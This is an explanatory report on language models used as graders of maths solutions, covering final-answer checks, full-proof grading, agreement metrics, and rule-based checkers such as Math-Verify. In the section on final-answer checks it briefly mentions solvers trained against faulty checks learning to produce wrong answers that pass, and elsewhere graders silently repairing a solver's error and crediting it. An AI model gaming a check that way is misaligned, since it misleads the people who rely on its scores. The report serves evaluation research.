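# Language models as graders of multi-step maths solutions: how they check answers and working, and which errors they miss

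## What a grader is asked to do, and how its mistakes are counted

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini can grade mathematics. It receives a problem and a worked solution, and writes a judgement on whether the solution is right. The model that judges is the grader, which researchers also call a judge, verifier, evaluator or critic. The solver is whoever wrote the solution. It may be a student, but in most of the experiments it is another language model.

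Benchmark makers use language models as graders because expert markers are slow and expensive. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built two graders from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One compares short answers with known ones, and the other marks whole proofs. MathArena, the evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), had a panel of models mark AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its team then reviewed every solution by hand.

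Developers use graders in training. A model writes many solutions and training makes the highly scored ones more likely, so the grader's scores determine what the model learns. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model trained this way, whose developers wanted a grader that gave marks close to human ones and was quick enough not to hold up training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system also used graders during the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), to score its candidate proofs and pick which ones to submit. Official markers gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold cutoff. The graders' own scores came to roughly 32, because they credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that the official markers gave one point each.

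Teachers already have software that checks students' answers. STACK, for example, uses computer algebra rather than a language model to compare a student's expression with the teacher's. A language model could also read the working. Mathematicians exploring new problems need a harder kind of check, because they have no correct solution to give the grader. For this reason, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested graders that see only the problem and the proof.

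### Verdicts, marks and first errors

A grader may have to give a verdict, a mark or the location of the first error. Naik and colleagues asked for a verdict, which is a single word, "correct" or "incorrect".

A mark records how much of the problem the solver has solved. Olympiads usually mark each problem from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, or rubric, that lists what earns or loses points. Luong and colleagues note that the great majority of solutions get either 5–7 points or 0–2, so they let their proof grader choose among four marks: 7 for a correct solution, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for real but partial progress and 0 for the rest. Giving a mark is harder than giving a verdict. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that a grader may find a gap without knowing how hard it is to close, and so can't tell how many points to deduct.

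*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of whether a grader can find the first error in a solution. The grader receives a solution cut into steps numbered from 0 and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. The test covers only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solver gets x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2, it is debatable whether those later steps are wrong.

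Results also depend on what else the grader can see. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a full setting, in which the grader has a marking scheme and a reference solution (a correct worked solution for comparison), with blind grading, in which it has only the problem and the candidate solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used a setting between the two, giving graders a reference solution and a general marking scale but not the problem's own marking scheme.

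### One problem and four solutions

Someone paints each diagonal of a regular pentagon in one of three colours. How many paintings are there, if two paintings that match only after a rotation count as different?

A polygon with $n$ sides has $n(n-3)/2$ diagonals, because each corner has diagonals to the $n-3$ corners other than itself and its two neighbours, and counting from every corner counts each diagonal twice. A pentagon therefore has 5 diagonals. Each can be painted in one of three colours, so there are $3^5 = 243$ ways to paint them.

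Four solvers hand in the solutions below. Each solution counts the diagonals in step 0, raises three to that power in step 1, and works out the result in step 2. A final-answer check covers only the stated result, which solvers often put in a `\boxed{}` command so that a program can find it. The table shows what a sound final-answer check and a sound reader of the working should each return.

| Solution | What the solver wrote | Final-answer check | Verdict on the working | First error |
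|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $n(n-3)/2 = 5$ diagonals, so $3^5 = 243$ | pass | correct | −1 |
| B | Every $n$-gon has $n$ diagonals, so 5, and $3^5 = 243$ | pass | incorrect | 0 |
| C | $n(n-3)/2 = 5$ diagonals, so $3^5 = 233$ | fail | incorrect | 2 |
| D | $n(n-3)/2 = 5$ diagonals; boxes $3^5$ and stops | pass | correct | −1 |

B's rule is false. It gives the right answer for a pentagon, but it gives 6 diagonals for a hexagon, which has 9. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this kind of error "numerical coincidence", where an unsound method happens to produce the right number. Most markers would have accepted a bare statement that a pentagon has five diagonals, since anyone can draw the figure and count, but B justified the number with a false rule. A grader can easily miss this by counting the diagonals itself, getting five, and passing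 the solution as though B had counted them. In an unreported repair like this, the grader fixes the solver's error in its own reasoning and gives the solver credit for the fix.

C shows how far a verdict and a mark can differ. It gets no credit from a final-answer check because its final answer is wrong. But it could get 6 out of 7 on the scale of Luong and colleagues, which has four possible marks, because its method is sound and its only fault is an arithmetic slip.

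Whether D passes depends on how the check compares expressions. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* include one that compares two expressions without simplifying them, which would reject $3^5$ when the expected answer is 243. Another subtracts one expression from the other and accepts if the difference simplifies to zero, so it would accept D. Luong and colleagues instruct their answer grader to accept equivalent forms and not to grade the reasoning, so B passes by design.

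### False passes and false fails

A false pass happens when the grader accepts a wrong solution, for example if a final-answer check accepts B. A false fail happens when the grader rejects a correct solution, for example if a literal comparison rejects D.

These mistakes are usually called "false positives" and "false negatives", but researchers use the terms in opposite senses. Naik and colleagues call accepting a flawed proof a false negative and rejecting a correct one a false positive, which makes sense if the grader is seen as a test for errors. For Dang and colleagues, a false positive is a high mark for a proof that human markers scored low, so accepting a flawed proof is a false positive. Grayzel uses the terms in the same sense as Dang.

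"False positive" can also mean a solution that reaches the right final answer by flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues use the term this way in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used it the same way. B is a false positive in this sense even if no language model grades it. In this report's terms, it is a false pass by a final-answer check.

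Researchers also use different cutoffs for a correct proof. In the datasets with 0–7 marks, Naik and colleagues count a proof as correct in their main results only if a human gave it 7. Grayzel and Dang and colleagues also accept 6. If a human gives C a 6, passing it counts as a grader mistake only in Naik's main results.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of a grader is raw agreement, the share of solutions on which its verdict matches the human one. It works badly when most solutions are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions are correct and 90 are wrong. Grader X rejects all of them and agrees with the humans 90 times. Grader Y accepts 9 of the 10 correct solutions and rejects 72 of the 90 wrong ones, so it agrees only 81 times. X scores higher, even though its verdicts give no information about which solutions are correct.

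Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. X scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, no better than random guessing, and Y scores (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%. Because the measure weights both kinds of mistake equally, it is the same whether a researcher calls the correct solutions "positive" or the wrong ones.

Cohen's kappa makes a different correction, subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

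$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were independent. Y passes 27 solutions in all and the humans pass 10, so $p_e = 0.27 \times 0.10 + 0.73 \times 0.90 = 0.684$, and $\kappa = (0.81 - 0.684)/(1 - 0.684) \approx 0.40$. For X the observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so $\kappa = 0$.

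On Grayzel's sample of 200 olympiad proofs, a grader that failed every proof would match the human verdicts 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Claude Opus 4.7, which Grayzel tested in 2026, matched them 85.5% of the time, only 14 points more, but its kappa was 0.68.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of solutions that are correct. If Y graded 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, with its error rates on each kind unchanged, its kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.70 while its balanced accuracy stayed at 85%. Kappas from datasets with different proportions of correct solutions are therefore not directly comparable.

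Balanced accuracy can also make a grader look better than it is. Of the 27 solutions that Y passes, 18 (two in three) are wrong, even though Y passes only one in five of the wrong solutions it grades. Both figures can be called "false pass rates", but they have different denominators. Grayzel reports that the strictest rule tested passes a proof only if three inexpensive models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) all pass it, and that about one in seven of its passes is wrong. The published figures imply that this rule wrongly accepts about 7% of the proofs that humans failed. Wang and colleagues use a third denominator, the number of solutions whose final answer is right.

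The F1 score is similarly ambiguous. It usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of passed solutions that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that pass). Zheng and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones, and require the grader to locate the error. If Y located the error in every wrong solution it rejected, it would score 0.85 by their formula, compared with 0.49 by the usual one.

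Naik and colleagues add self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a grader returns the same verdict three times in a row. It measures only whether verdicts are stable, so a grader that accepted every proof would score 100%.

### Measuring agreement between marks

For marks from 0 to 7, a miss by one point matters less than a miss by six. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) builds this in:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h,g} (h-g)^2\, O_{hg}}{\sum_{h,g} (h-g)^2\, E_{hg}}$$

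Here $h$ is the human's mark and $g$ is the grader's. $O_{hg}$ is the number of solutions that received that pair of marks, and $E_{hg}$ is the number expected if marks were paired at random. Ospanov and colleagues also divide every squared difference by 49, the largest possible on this scale, but that factor cancels. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose a human marks the four pentagon solutions 7, 1, 6 and 7, and two graders mark them as follows.

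| | A | B | C | D | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | |
| Grader P | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | −0.04 |
| Grader Q | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0.93 |

P differs from the human mark only on B, by 6 points, so its average squared difference is 36/4 = 9. Pairing every human mark with every one of P's marks gives an average squared difference of 138/16 ≈ 8.6, and 1 − 9/8.6 is just below zero. Q is off by one point every time, so its average squared difference is 1. The average over all pairs for Q is 214/16 ≈ 13.4, and 1 − 1/13.4 ≈ 0.93.

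P gives the same mark as the human on three of the four solutions, but its QWK is below chance. Q never gives the same mark, yet its QWK is 0.93, which is close to perfect. Scoring Q higher is reasonable if the marks are used to rank solutions. But if only a 7 counts as a pass, Q rejects both correct solutions, A and D, and its QWK does not show this. This is a good reason to measure bias as well, which is the average amount by which a grader marks too high or too low. Q's bias is −1.

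As a human benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues report that two experts who marked 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad reached a QWK of 0.76. The experts gave identical marks 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. The paper cites a QWK of 0.70 as acceptable for educational scoring in general, but cautions that this threshold is not a universal rule.

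Correlation, another common measure, records whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so Q's correlation with the human is a perfect 1 despite four wrong marks. Averaging can also make a grader look more accurate than it is, because errors on single proofs partly cancel. Luong and colleagues' proof grader reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with human experts on two sets of problems, but those figures compare each solver's average over 30 problems. When they asked models to sort individual proofs into four categories, the best, OpenAI's o3 in 2025, agreed with the humans on 54.0%. Averaging explains only part of the drop, because those models also lacked the reference solutions and grading guidelines that the proof grader had.

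### Three views on how far to trust a grader

Some people would compare only the final answer, because that check takes little effort and is rarely wrong, and would pick problems whose answers are hard to guess. Others would have a capable model read the whole solution, ideally alongside a reference solution and a marking scheme, because wrong working can lead to a right answer and many proofs have no final answer to compare. Still others would treat a model's pass as provisional until it is confirmed by a human expert or a formal proof checker (a program such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules). They would do so because several models can miss the same error, as they did on Problems 3 and 6 of the 2026 IMO.

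## The case for comparing only the final answer

When a benchmark maker knows that the answer to a problem is 243, a program can check a solution with one comparison. This takes almost no compute. With the same settings, the result is the same every time, and it doesn't depend on the solution's length, writing quality or method. The program only has to recognise whether two expressions are equal, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

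A pass means little if the solver could easily have guessed the answer. Suppose a solver can work out 30 of 100 problems and guesses blindly on the other 70. If every problem is multiple choice with five options, about 14 guesses will be right, so roughly a third of the passes are luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On 100 problems of that kind, the same solver can expect 0.07 lucky guesses, or about one lucky pass in 430. Luck is more common in practice, because a solver can improve its guesses by trying small cases and spotting a pattern. Faulty working also sometimes leads to the right number, as it did for B. Benchmark makers can still make luck rarer by choosing problems with many plausible answers.

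In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) chose only problems with a final answer, even though they were studying proofs. Their benchmark, ProofRank, compares how concise, varied and easy to follow models' proofs are on 382 competition problems. They point out that models have known biases when they judge whole proofs, and that the models strong enough to do it reliably cost too much to run on a large scale. A cheaper grader is enough if it has an answer key, because "the known answer lightens the load for the weaker judge".

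*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) argues that graders that look for errors in the working are unstable and expensive, and have not proved much better than answer checks for training models. The paper predates the 2026 graders that Grayzel and Ospanov and colleagues tested.

Model developers also worry that a solver trained against a faulty check will learn to produce wrong answers that the check accepts. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks by Gupta and Joshi (2026), DeepSeek chose rule-based checks for its R1 model because they are hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi think the choice was sound because false passes do more damage than false fails. In experiments they cite by Rad and colleagues (2026), the false pass rate and the false fail rate always added up to 70%. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were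 false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. The gap between the first two scores is small, and the tasks were programming problems rather than maths.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* urges all developers and researchers to use the company's rule-based checker, Math-Verify, for their own maths evaluations. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the team inspected several checkers by hand, dropped two, and used Math-Verify extensively in developing their models. In the newer *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (October 2026), a rule-based program still grades first, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is "a fallback rather than the primary grader".

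### How a program compares two answers

The program first has to find the answer. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical search order for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The program looks for the benchmark's own answer marker, then for a box, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and finally takes the last number in the text. This last step can pick the wrong number. If a solver ends with "so there are 243 ways to paint the 5 diagonals", the program extracts 5 instead of 243.

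The same researchers read only the last `\boxed{}` for harder problems. In most of their experiments on the MATH benchmark, they counted an answer as wrong if the program couldn't parse it, which treats a formatting fault as a mathematical one. In an experiment on the length of reasoning, they ended the prompt with "Final answer:" and an open box for the model to fill, and put outputs without a valid box in a separate category.

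These choices can change a benchmark score a lot. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lambert and colleagues' report on the Tülu 3 models found that the extraction method alone can move MATH scores by up to 10 points. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that changing only the scoring program moved scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, by about 80 points. This case is extreme because the solvers were Qwen3 base models, which have had little training in following answer formats. For Qwen3-8B, about 18 points came from accepting equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

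Next, the program puts the answer into a standard form. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Math-Verify repairs malformed roots and fractions, removes stray spaces and boxes, and converts the result into an expression for SymPy, a Python algebra library. It has special rules for percentages, matrices, sets and intervals. The Skywork team warns that parsing the answer key can alter the expression, so the program may compare the solver's answer with an expression that differs from the benchmark's original.

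The program then compares the two expressions, starting with the easiest tests. It checks whether the text matches and whether the expressions have the same structure, as $a+b$ and $b+a$ do. It checks whether numbers agree to a set precision, so 0.333333 can match 1/3. Like STACK, it can also test whether the difference between the expressions simplifies to zero. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the key is $2\sqrt{2}$ and a model answers $\sqrt{8}$. The answer should pass because $\sqrt{8}-2\sqrt{2}$ simplifies to zero.

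Some equivalent answers still fail these tests, so many benchmark makers pass every rejected answer to a language model. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 for this and also gives it a step-by-step reference solution. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) takes a majority vote of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* calls the model on a maths problem only if the answer key is a verbal description that no program can match. This recovers fewer correct answers but gives the model fewer chances to accept wrong ones.

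### What the model is told to do

CompassVerifier is a family of models that Liu and colleagues trained to compare answers. They also published the prompts they used with general models such as GPT-4o. The grader receives the question, the answer key and the solver's whole response. The basic prompt has four main parts:

- **The key.** The grader must treat the key as correct and the question as valid, and must not work out the answer again.
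- **The working.** The grader must compare only the final answers and ignore any errors in the reasoning.
- **Equivalence.** Answers match if they mean the same thing in different forms. If a question has several parts, every part must match.
- **Missing answers.** The grader can return "invalid" as well as "correct" or "incorrect". This covers responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. One of the longer prompts also covers responses that contain reasoning but no final answer.

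Under these instructions a grader should pass B, and also D, since the question doesn't ask the solver to work out $3^5$.

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on what the question asks for. Liu and colleagues catalogued more than 30 recurring causes of error and gave a ruling for each. If the question asks the solver to simplify an expression, an equal but unsimplified answer is wrong. An interval that includes an endpoint doesn't match one that excludes it. If a solver changes its answer partway through, the later answer counts. Some of these rulings are hard to write into an algebra program, because its input is the two expressions without the question.

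The prompts also differ in how much rounding they allow. One allows a 1% difference for floating-point variation, while two others have the grader check whether the values match when rounded appropriately. A grader that applied the 1% rule to whole numbers would accept 245 as the answer to the pentagon problem.

Petrov and colleagues follow Luong and colleagues in using a language model to match final answers. Their model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, also has to confirm in a second call that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. This is meant to remove incomplete and lucky solutions. On 200 random solutions, the two checks together agreed with GPT-5.4's judgement of the full proof 93.5% of the time, after the researchers had settled disagreements by hand. They didn't do this for cases where the two models agreed, so the figure would not reflect any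 error that both models made.

### Correct answers that rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 2025 model. Gupta and Joshi, citing this study, report that at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. GPT-4o decided which answers really matched the key, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (kappa of 0.93).

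The table gives the recall of each checker on problems from four training datasets.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Verl mostly compares text, which helps explain why it does worst. The others can interpret mathematical notation but still miss some equivalent answers. In one example, the problem was to find the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross, if no three meet at one point. The answer key was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 corners from $n$. A solver wrote $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same number, and the checker rejected it. In another example, the key was $\pi/4$ and the solver wrote 45°.

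Huang and colleagues found that the checkers' recall was lower for stronger solvers, which they attributed to the harder problems that only strong solvers get right. Solvers in late 2026 are much stronger than those tested, which could lower recall further, but they may also follow formatting instructions better, which could raise it. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the three checkers' recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

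Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, report a result that looks much worse. They collected 226,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini-high marked it correct. They then reviewed 200 of these answers by hand and confirmed that 199 were correct. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

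The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, while Huang and colleagues report shares of correct answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker with a recall of 0.86 rejects all 200 wrong ones. It would also reject 112 correct ones, so 36% of its rejections would be mistakes. The two studies used different checkers and problems, but their results are compatible.

Marking correct answers wrong also slows training, because a solver learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same score. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language models used as graders.

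A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. Gupta and Joshi cite a September 2026 audit by E. Xin, who rewrote answer keys in mathematically identical forms and compared each rewrite with the original. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on almost half of them. A rule-based check is therefore repeatable only if researchers publish the checker's name, version and settings.

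### Wrong answers that pass, and keys that are wrong

Rules sometimes accept wrong answers too. Xin found a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. It makes sense for decimals but not for counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake. For example, a hexagon has 9 diagonals, so there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ ways to paint them in three colours, but this checker would also accept 19,684. It would reject 244 for a pentagon, whose 5 diagonals can be painted in $3^5 = 243$ ways, because 243 is below the threshold.

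A wrong answer key causes errors however well the comparison works. Gupta and Joshi report that, to build a deliberately faulty dataset, Zhu and Kang (2026) collected model answers that had been marked wrong, and found that 16.4% were correct. These had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalence, so 16.4% isn't the share of keys that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in the PRM800K dataset are wrong, but those labels are for individual steps, so the estimate is weak evidence about final answers. Xu and colleagues' two models identified three questions with wrong keys in their dataset.

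Liu and colleagues' prompts can't catch errors in the answer key, because they tell the grader never to question it. *RePro* (2026) addresses this before grading starts. It rewrites benchmark problems, translates them into Lean, and has an automated prover look for a proof of each answer. It keeps a problem only if Lean accepts the proof and the proved answer is the quantity the question asks for. This protects against a wrong calculation, though the translation into Lean could still misstate the problem.

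When the answer key is wrong, a grader that compares only final answers rejects every correct answer, but it still rejects most wrong ones because they rarely match the key. Gupta and Joshi give an example from Zuo and colleagues (2025), who used a model's most common answer to each problem as the key. At the start of training, 92% of the resulting verdicts were correct, even though only 37% of the keys were.

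This protection disappears if the wrong key matches a mistake the solver tends to make. When Zhu and Kang used models' own wrong answers as keys in training, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

### What a language model repairs, and what it gets wrong

A language model can recognise that two answers are equivalent even when nobody has written a rule for that case. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) present cases where the symbolic checkers in two popular packages, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail. They propose using a language model instead, and report clear improvements across different notations and answer formats. Some of the failures a language model can avoid are trivial. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes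 Math-Verify failing to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`, two commands that print the same fraction at different sizes. A programmer can fix this case with one line of code, but can't anticipate every variation.

However, a model may also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite MATH-500 results from Cai and colleagues (2025) in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some model-based checkers even accept responses with no real content.

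Using the model only on answers that the rules reject limits the errors it can introduce, because it can add passes but not remove them. How well this works depends on the model. When Huang and colleagues added DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1 problems, recall rose from 0.877 to 0.903 and precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954. For every 1,000 correct answers, that is 26 more correct passes and about 33 more false passes. With general-verifier, a model of similar size trained to compare answers, there were 99 more correct passes and roughly 10 more false ones.

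Liu and colleagues built a test, VerifierBench, from the cases that are hardest for models to judge. They started with more than 1.3 million responses and removed those on which several models, or several prompts for one model, gave the same verdict. Human annotators judged about 5,000 of the disputed answers. Most were wrong, which suggests that models lean towards accepting answers. On the maths questions in the final test, GPT-4.1 was right 66.6% of the time and the largest CompassVerifier model 84.1%. These scores are a poor guide to how well the models judge ordinary answers, because Liu and colleagues had removed the easy ones.

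CompassVerifier had an advantage on this test because its training data came from the same collection. It also did better on the hard part of VerifyBench, which other researchers built, scoring 89.7% to DeepSeek-V3's 81.8%. But when Liu and colleagues replaced their own prompt with VerifyBench's, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy there fell by about 3 points and Qwen2.5-72B's by about 15. This sensitivity to the prompt makes a model-based check harder to reproduce, even though the task is simple.

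The benefit of using a specialised model to compare answers during training also varies. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers were not whole numbers. It scored 8.9% on the 2024 AIME when Math-Verify supplied the rewards and 21.2% when CompassVerifier did. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which xVerify, another specialised model, compared answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained solver by only 0.8 points.

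The type of answer may explain some of this difference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with answers checked by rules and training with answers checked by a language model. The choice made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference on a collection with more complex answers. A benchmark maker who sticks to numerical answers can therefore save compute by using a rule-based check instead of a language model, with little loss.

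## The case for having a model grade the whole solution

A benchmark limited to numerical answers has to leave out most proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The solver must prove that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are all greater than $d$ for every large enough odd $n$. The problem states the conclusion, so only the argument can be graded.

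Benchmark makers can rewrite some proof problems to have a numerical answer. Luong and colleagues took a question that asked whether a certain integer exists, which a solver could guess, and asked for the smallest such integer instead. The new version is harder to guess, but a solver can still get it right without proving anything.

Luong and colleagues give an example of a correct answer with an incomplete proof. The problem is to find every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 assumed that $g$ was linear, found $g(x) = 5x$, and gave it as the only solution. This answer is correct and would pass a final-answer check. But o3 never ruled out functions that aren't linear, which is the hard part, and Luong and colleagues say the solution would earn little or nothing at an olympiad.

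People can catch this kind of gap, but slowly. Ma and colleagues needed three experts with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience to mark 435 proofs. Two experts first practised on 108 solutions to settle how to mark, and 41% of the proofs were marked by more than one expert. A developer who wants to compare 170 versions of a model on 30 problems, as Luong and colleagues did, has 5,100 solutions to mark. In May 2026, Grayzel paid about a sixth of a cent per proof for the cheapest model tested. At that price, grading all 5,100 solutions would cost around $8.

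### What reading the working involves

The grader has to check the algebra, the choice of formulas and the conclusion. It should recompute each line of algebra from the one before, and trying a few numbers often exposes a bad line quickly. It should check that each formula applies to the problem and that the formula's conditions hold. Finally, it should check that the solver answered the question and covered every case. o3's solution fails this last check, although its algebra is right.

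Another example from Luong and colleagues shows why the grader needs to do all of this for itself. The problem is to show that $x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2 \ge xyzt$ for positive numbers with $2(x+y+z+t) \ge xyzt$. The solver starts with a standard inequality between the ordinary average and the geometric mean:

$$x+y+z+t \ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$$

The inequality needs numbers that aren't negative, and these are positive, so the formula applies. The solver then "substitutes" it into the given condition and writes:

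$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt} \ge xyzt$$

This doesn't follow, because knowing that $2(x+y+z+t)$ is at least as large as each of the two sides doesn't show which side is larger. If $x = 100$ and the other three numbers are 1, the condition holds, since $206 \ge 100$, but the left side of the new line is about 25 and the right side is 100.

A human marker gave this solution 0 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, repeated the substitution in its own write-up and accepted it. Testing the substitution with one set of numbers would have caught the error.

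### A prompt for marks

ProofAutoGrader receives the problem, a reference solution, the problem's own marking guidelines and the solution to mark. Its prompt tells it to act as a strict olympiad marker and sets conditions for its four marks (7, 6, 1 and 0). A complete proof can still get 7 if the solver tried and dropped a wrong approach along the way. A solution that leaves a major part unproved cannot get 6, and a 1 requires substantial progress that the guidelines explicitly mention.

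The grader then works through four stages:

1. It reads the reference solution and guidelines and picks out the key steps.
2. It verifies every step of the submitted solution and lists all the flaws and gaps. The prompt has a warning here about solutions that "pretend" to be correct.
3. It decides how much real progress the solver made.
4. It compares its findings with the guidelines and chooses a mark.

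The model writes a justification, then gives the mark between two tags. The tags may appear only once, because a program reads the mark from the first pair it finds.

The prompt gives detailed instructions for awarding credit but only a general one for checking the mathematics, which is to verify the validity and rigour of each step. It doesn't instruct the model to recompute the algebra or test a formula's conditions, leaving the model to decide how to check each step.

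ProofAutoGrader also gives the marking guidelines priority over the general scale, which can lower the score of a solver who uses an unexpected method. In one geometry problem, a solver found a new approach but left a condition out of the main lemma. The human marker thought the omission was easy to fix and gave the solution 6. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false as written.

Ma and colleagues' standard prompt uses a different order of priority, with mathematical validity first, then any constraints in the problem, then the marking scheme, and the reference solution last. If a solver uses another valid method, the grader has to match the steps to the parts of the scheme that do the same job. It may give credit for a claim only if the solver justified it, a rule meant to stop the grader from repairing the argument without reporting it. The grader returns a mark from 0 to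 7, an assessment that explains how the points add up, and a list of specific errors.

The marking scheme matters in both prompts. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Each scheme lists the steps that earn points, the things that earn nothing, and the deductions. In one problem, the solver must prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of the three main steps after that. A solver who stops after the first main step can get at most 3, and one who only works through examples gets 0.

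### A prompt for the first error

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, wanted to know whether small models become less confident when they make a mistake. This required finding the first error in thousands of solutions, a task Theron gave to Claude Opus 5.5. The grader received the problem, a reference solution, the correct answer and the solver's numbered steps, but not the solver's confidence ratings.

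The prompt asks for the earliest step that contains an error, and lists what counts:

| Error in the prompt's list | Main check it belongs to |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mistake | Algebra |
| Wrong operation or formula | Choice of formula |
| Unjustified or false assumption | Choice of formula, or its conditions |
| Misread quantity | Whether the solution answers the question |
| Step that does not follow | All of them |

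It also lists what doesn't count as an error. The grader should ignore style, and should not penalise a valid method that differs from the reference or correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result. Suppose a solver believes that a hexagon has 6 diagonals and works out that there are $3^6 = 729$ ways to paint them in three colours. The mismatch with the correct number, 19,683, shows up only in the last step. But the arithmetic in that step is right, so the grader has to go back to the step where the solver miscounted the diagonals.

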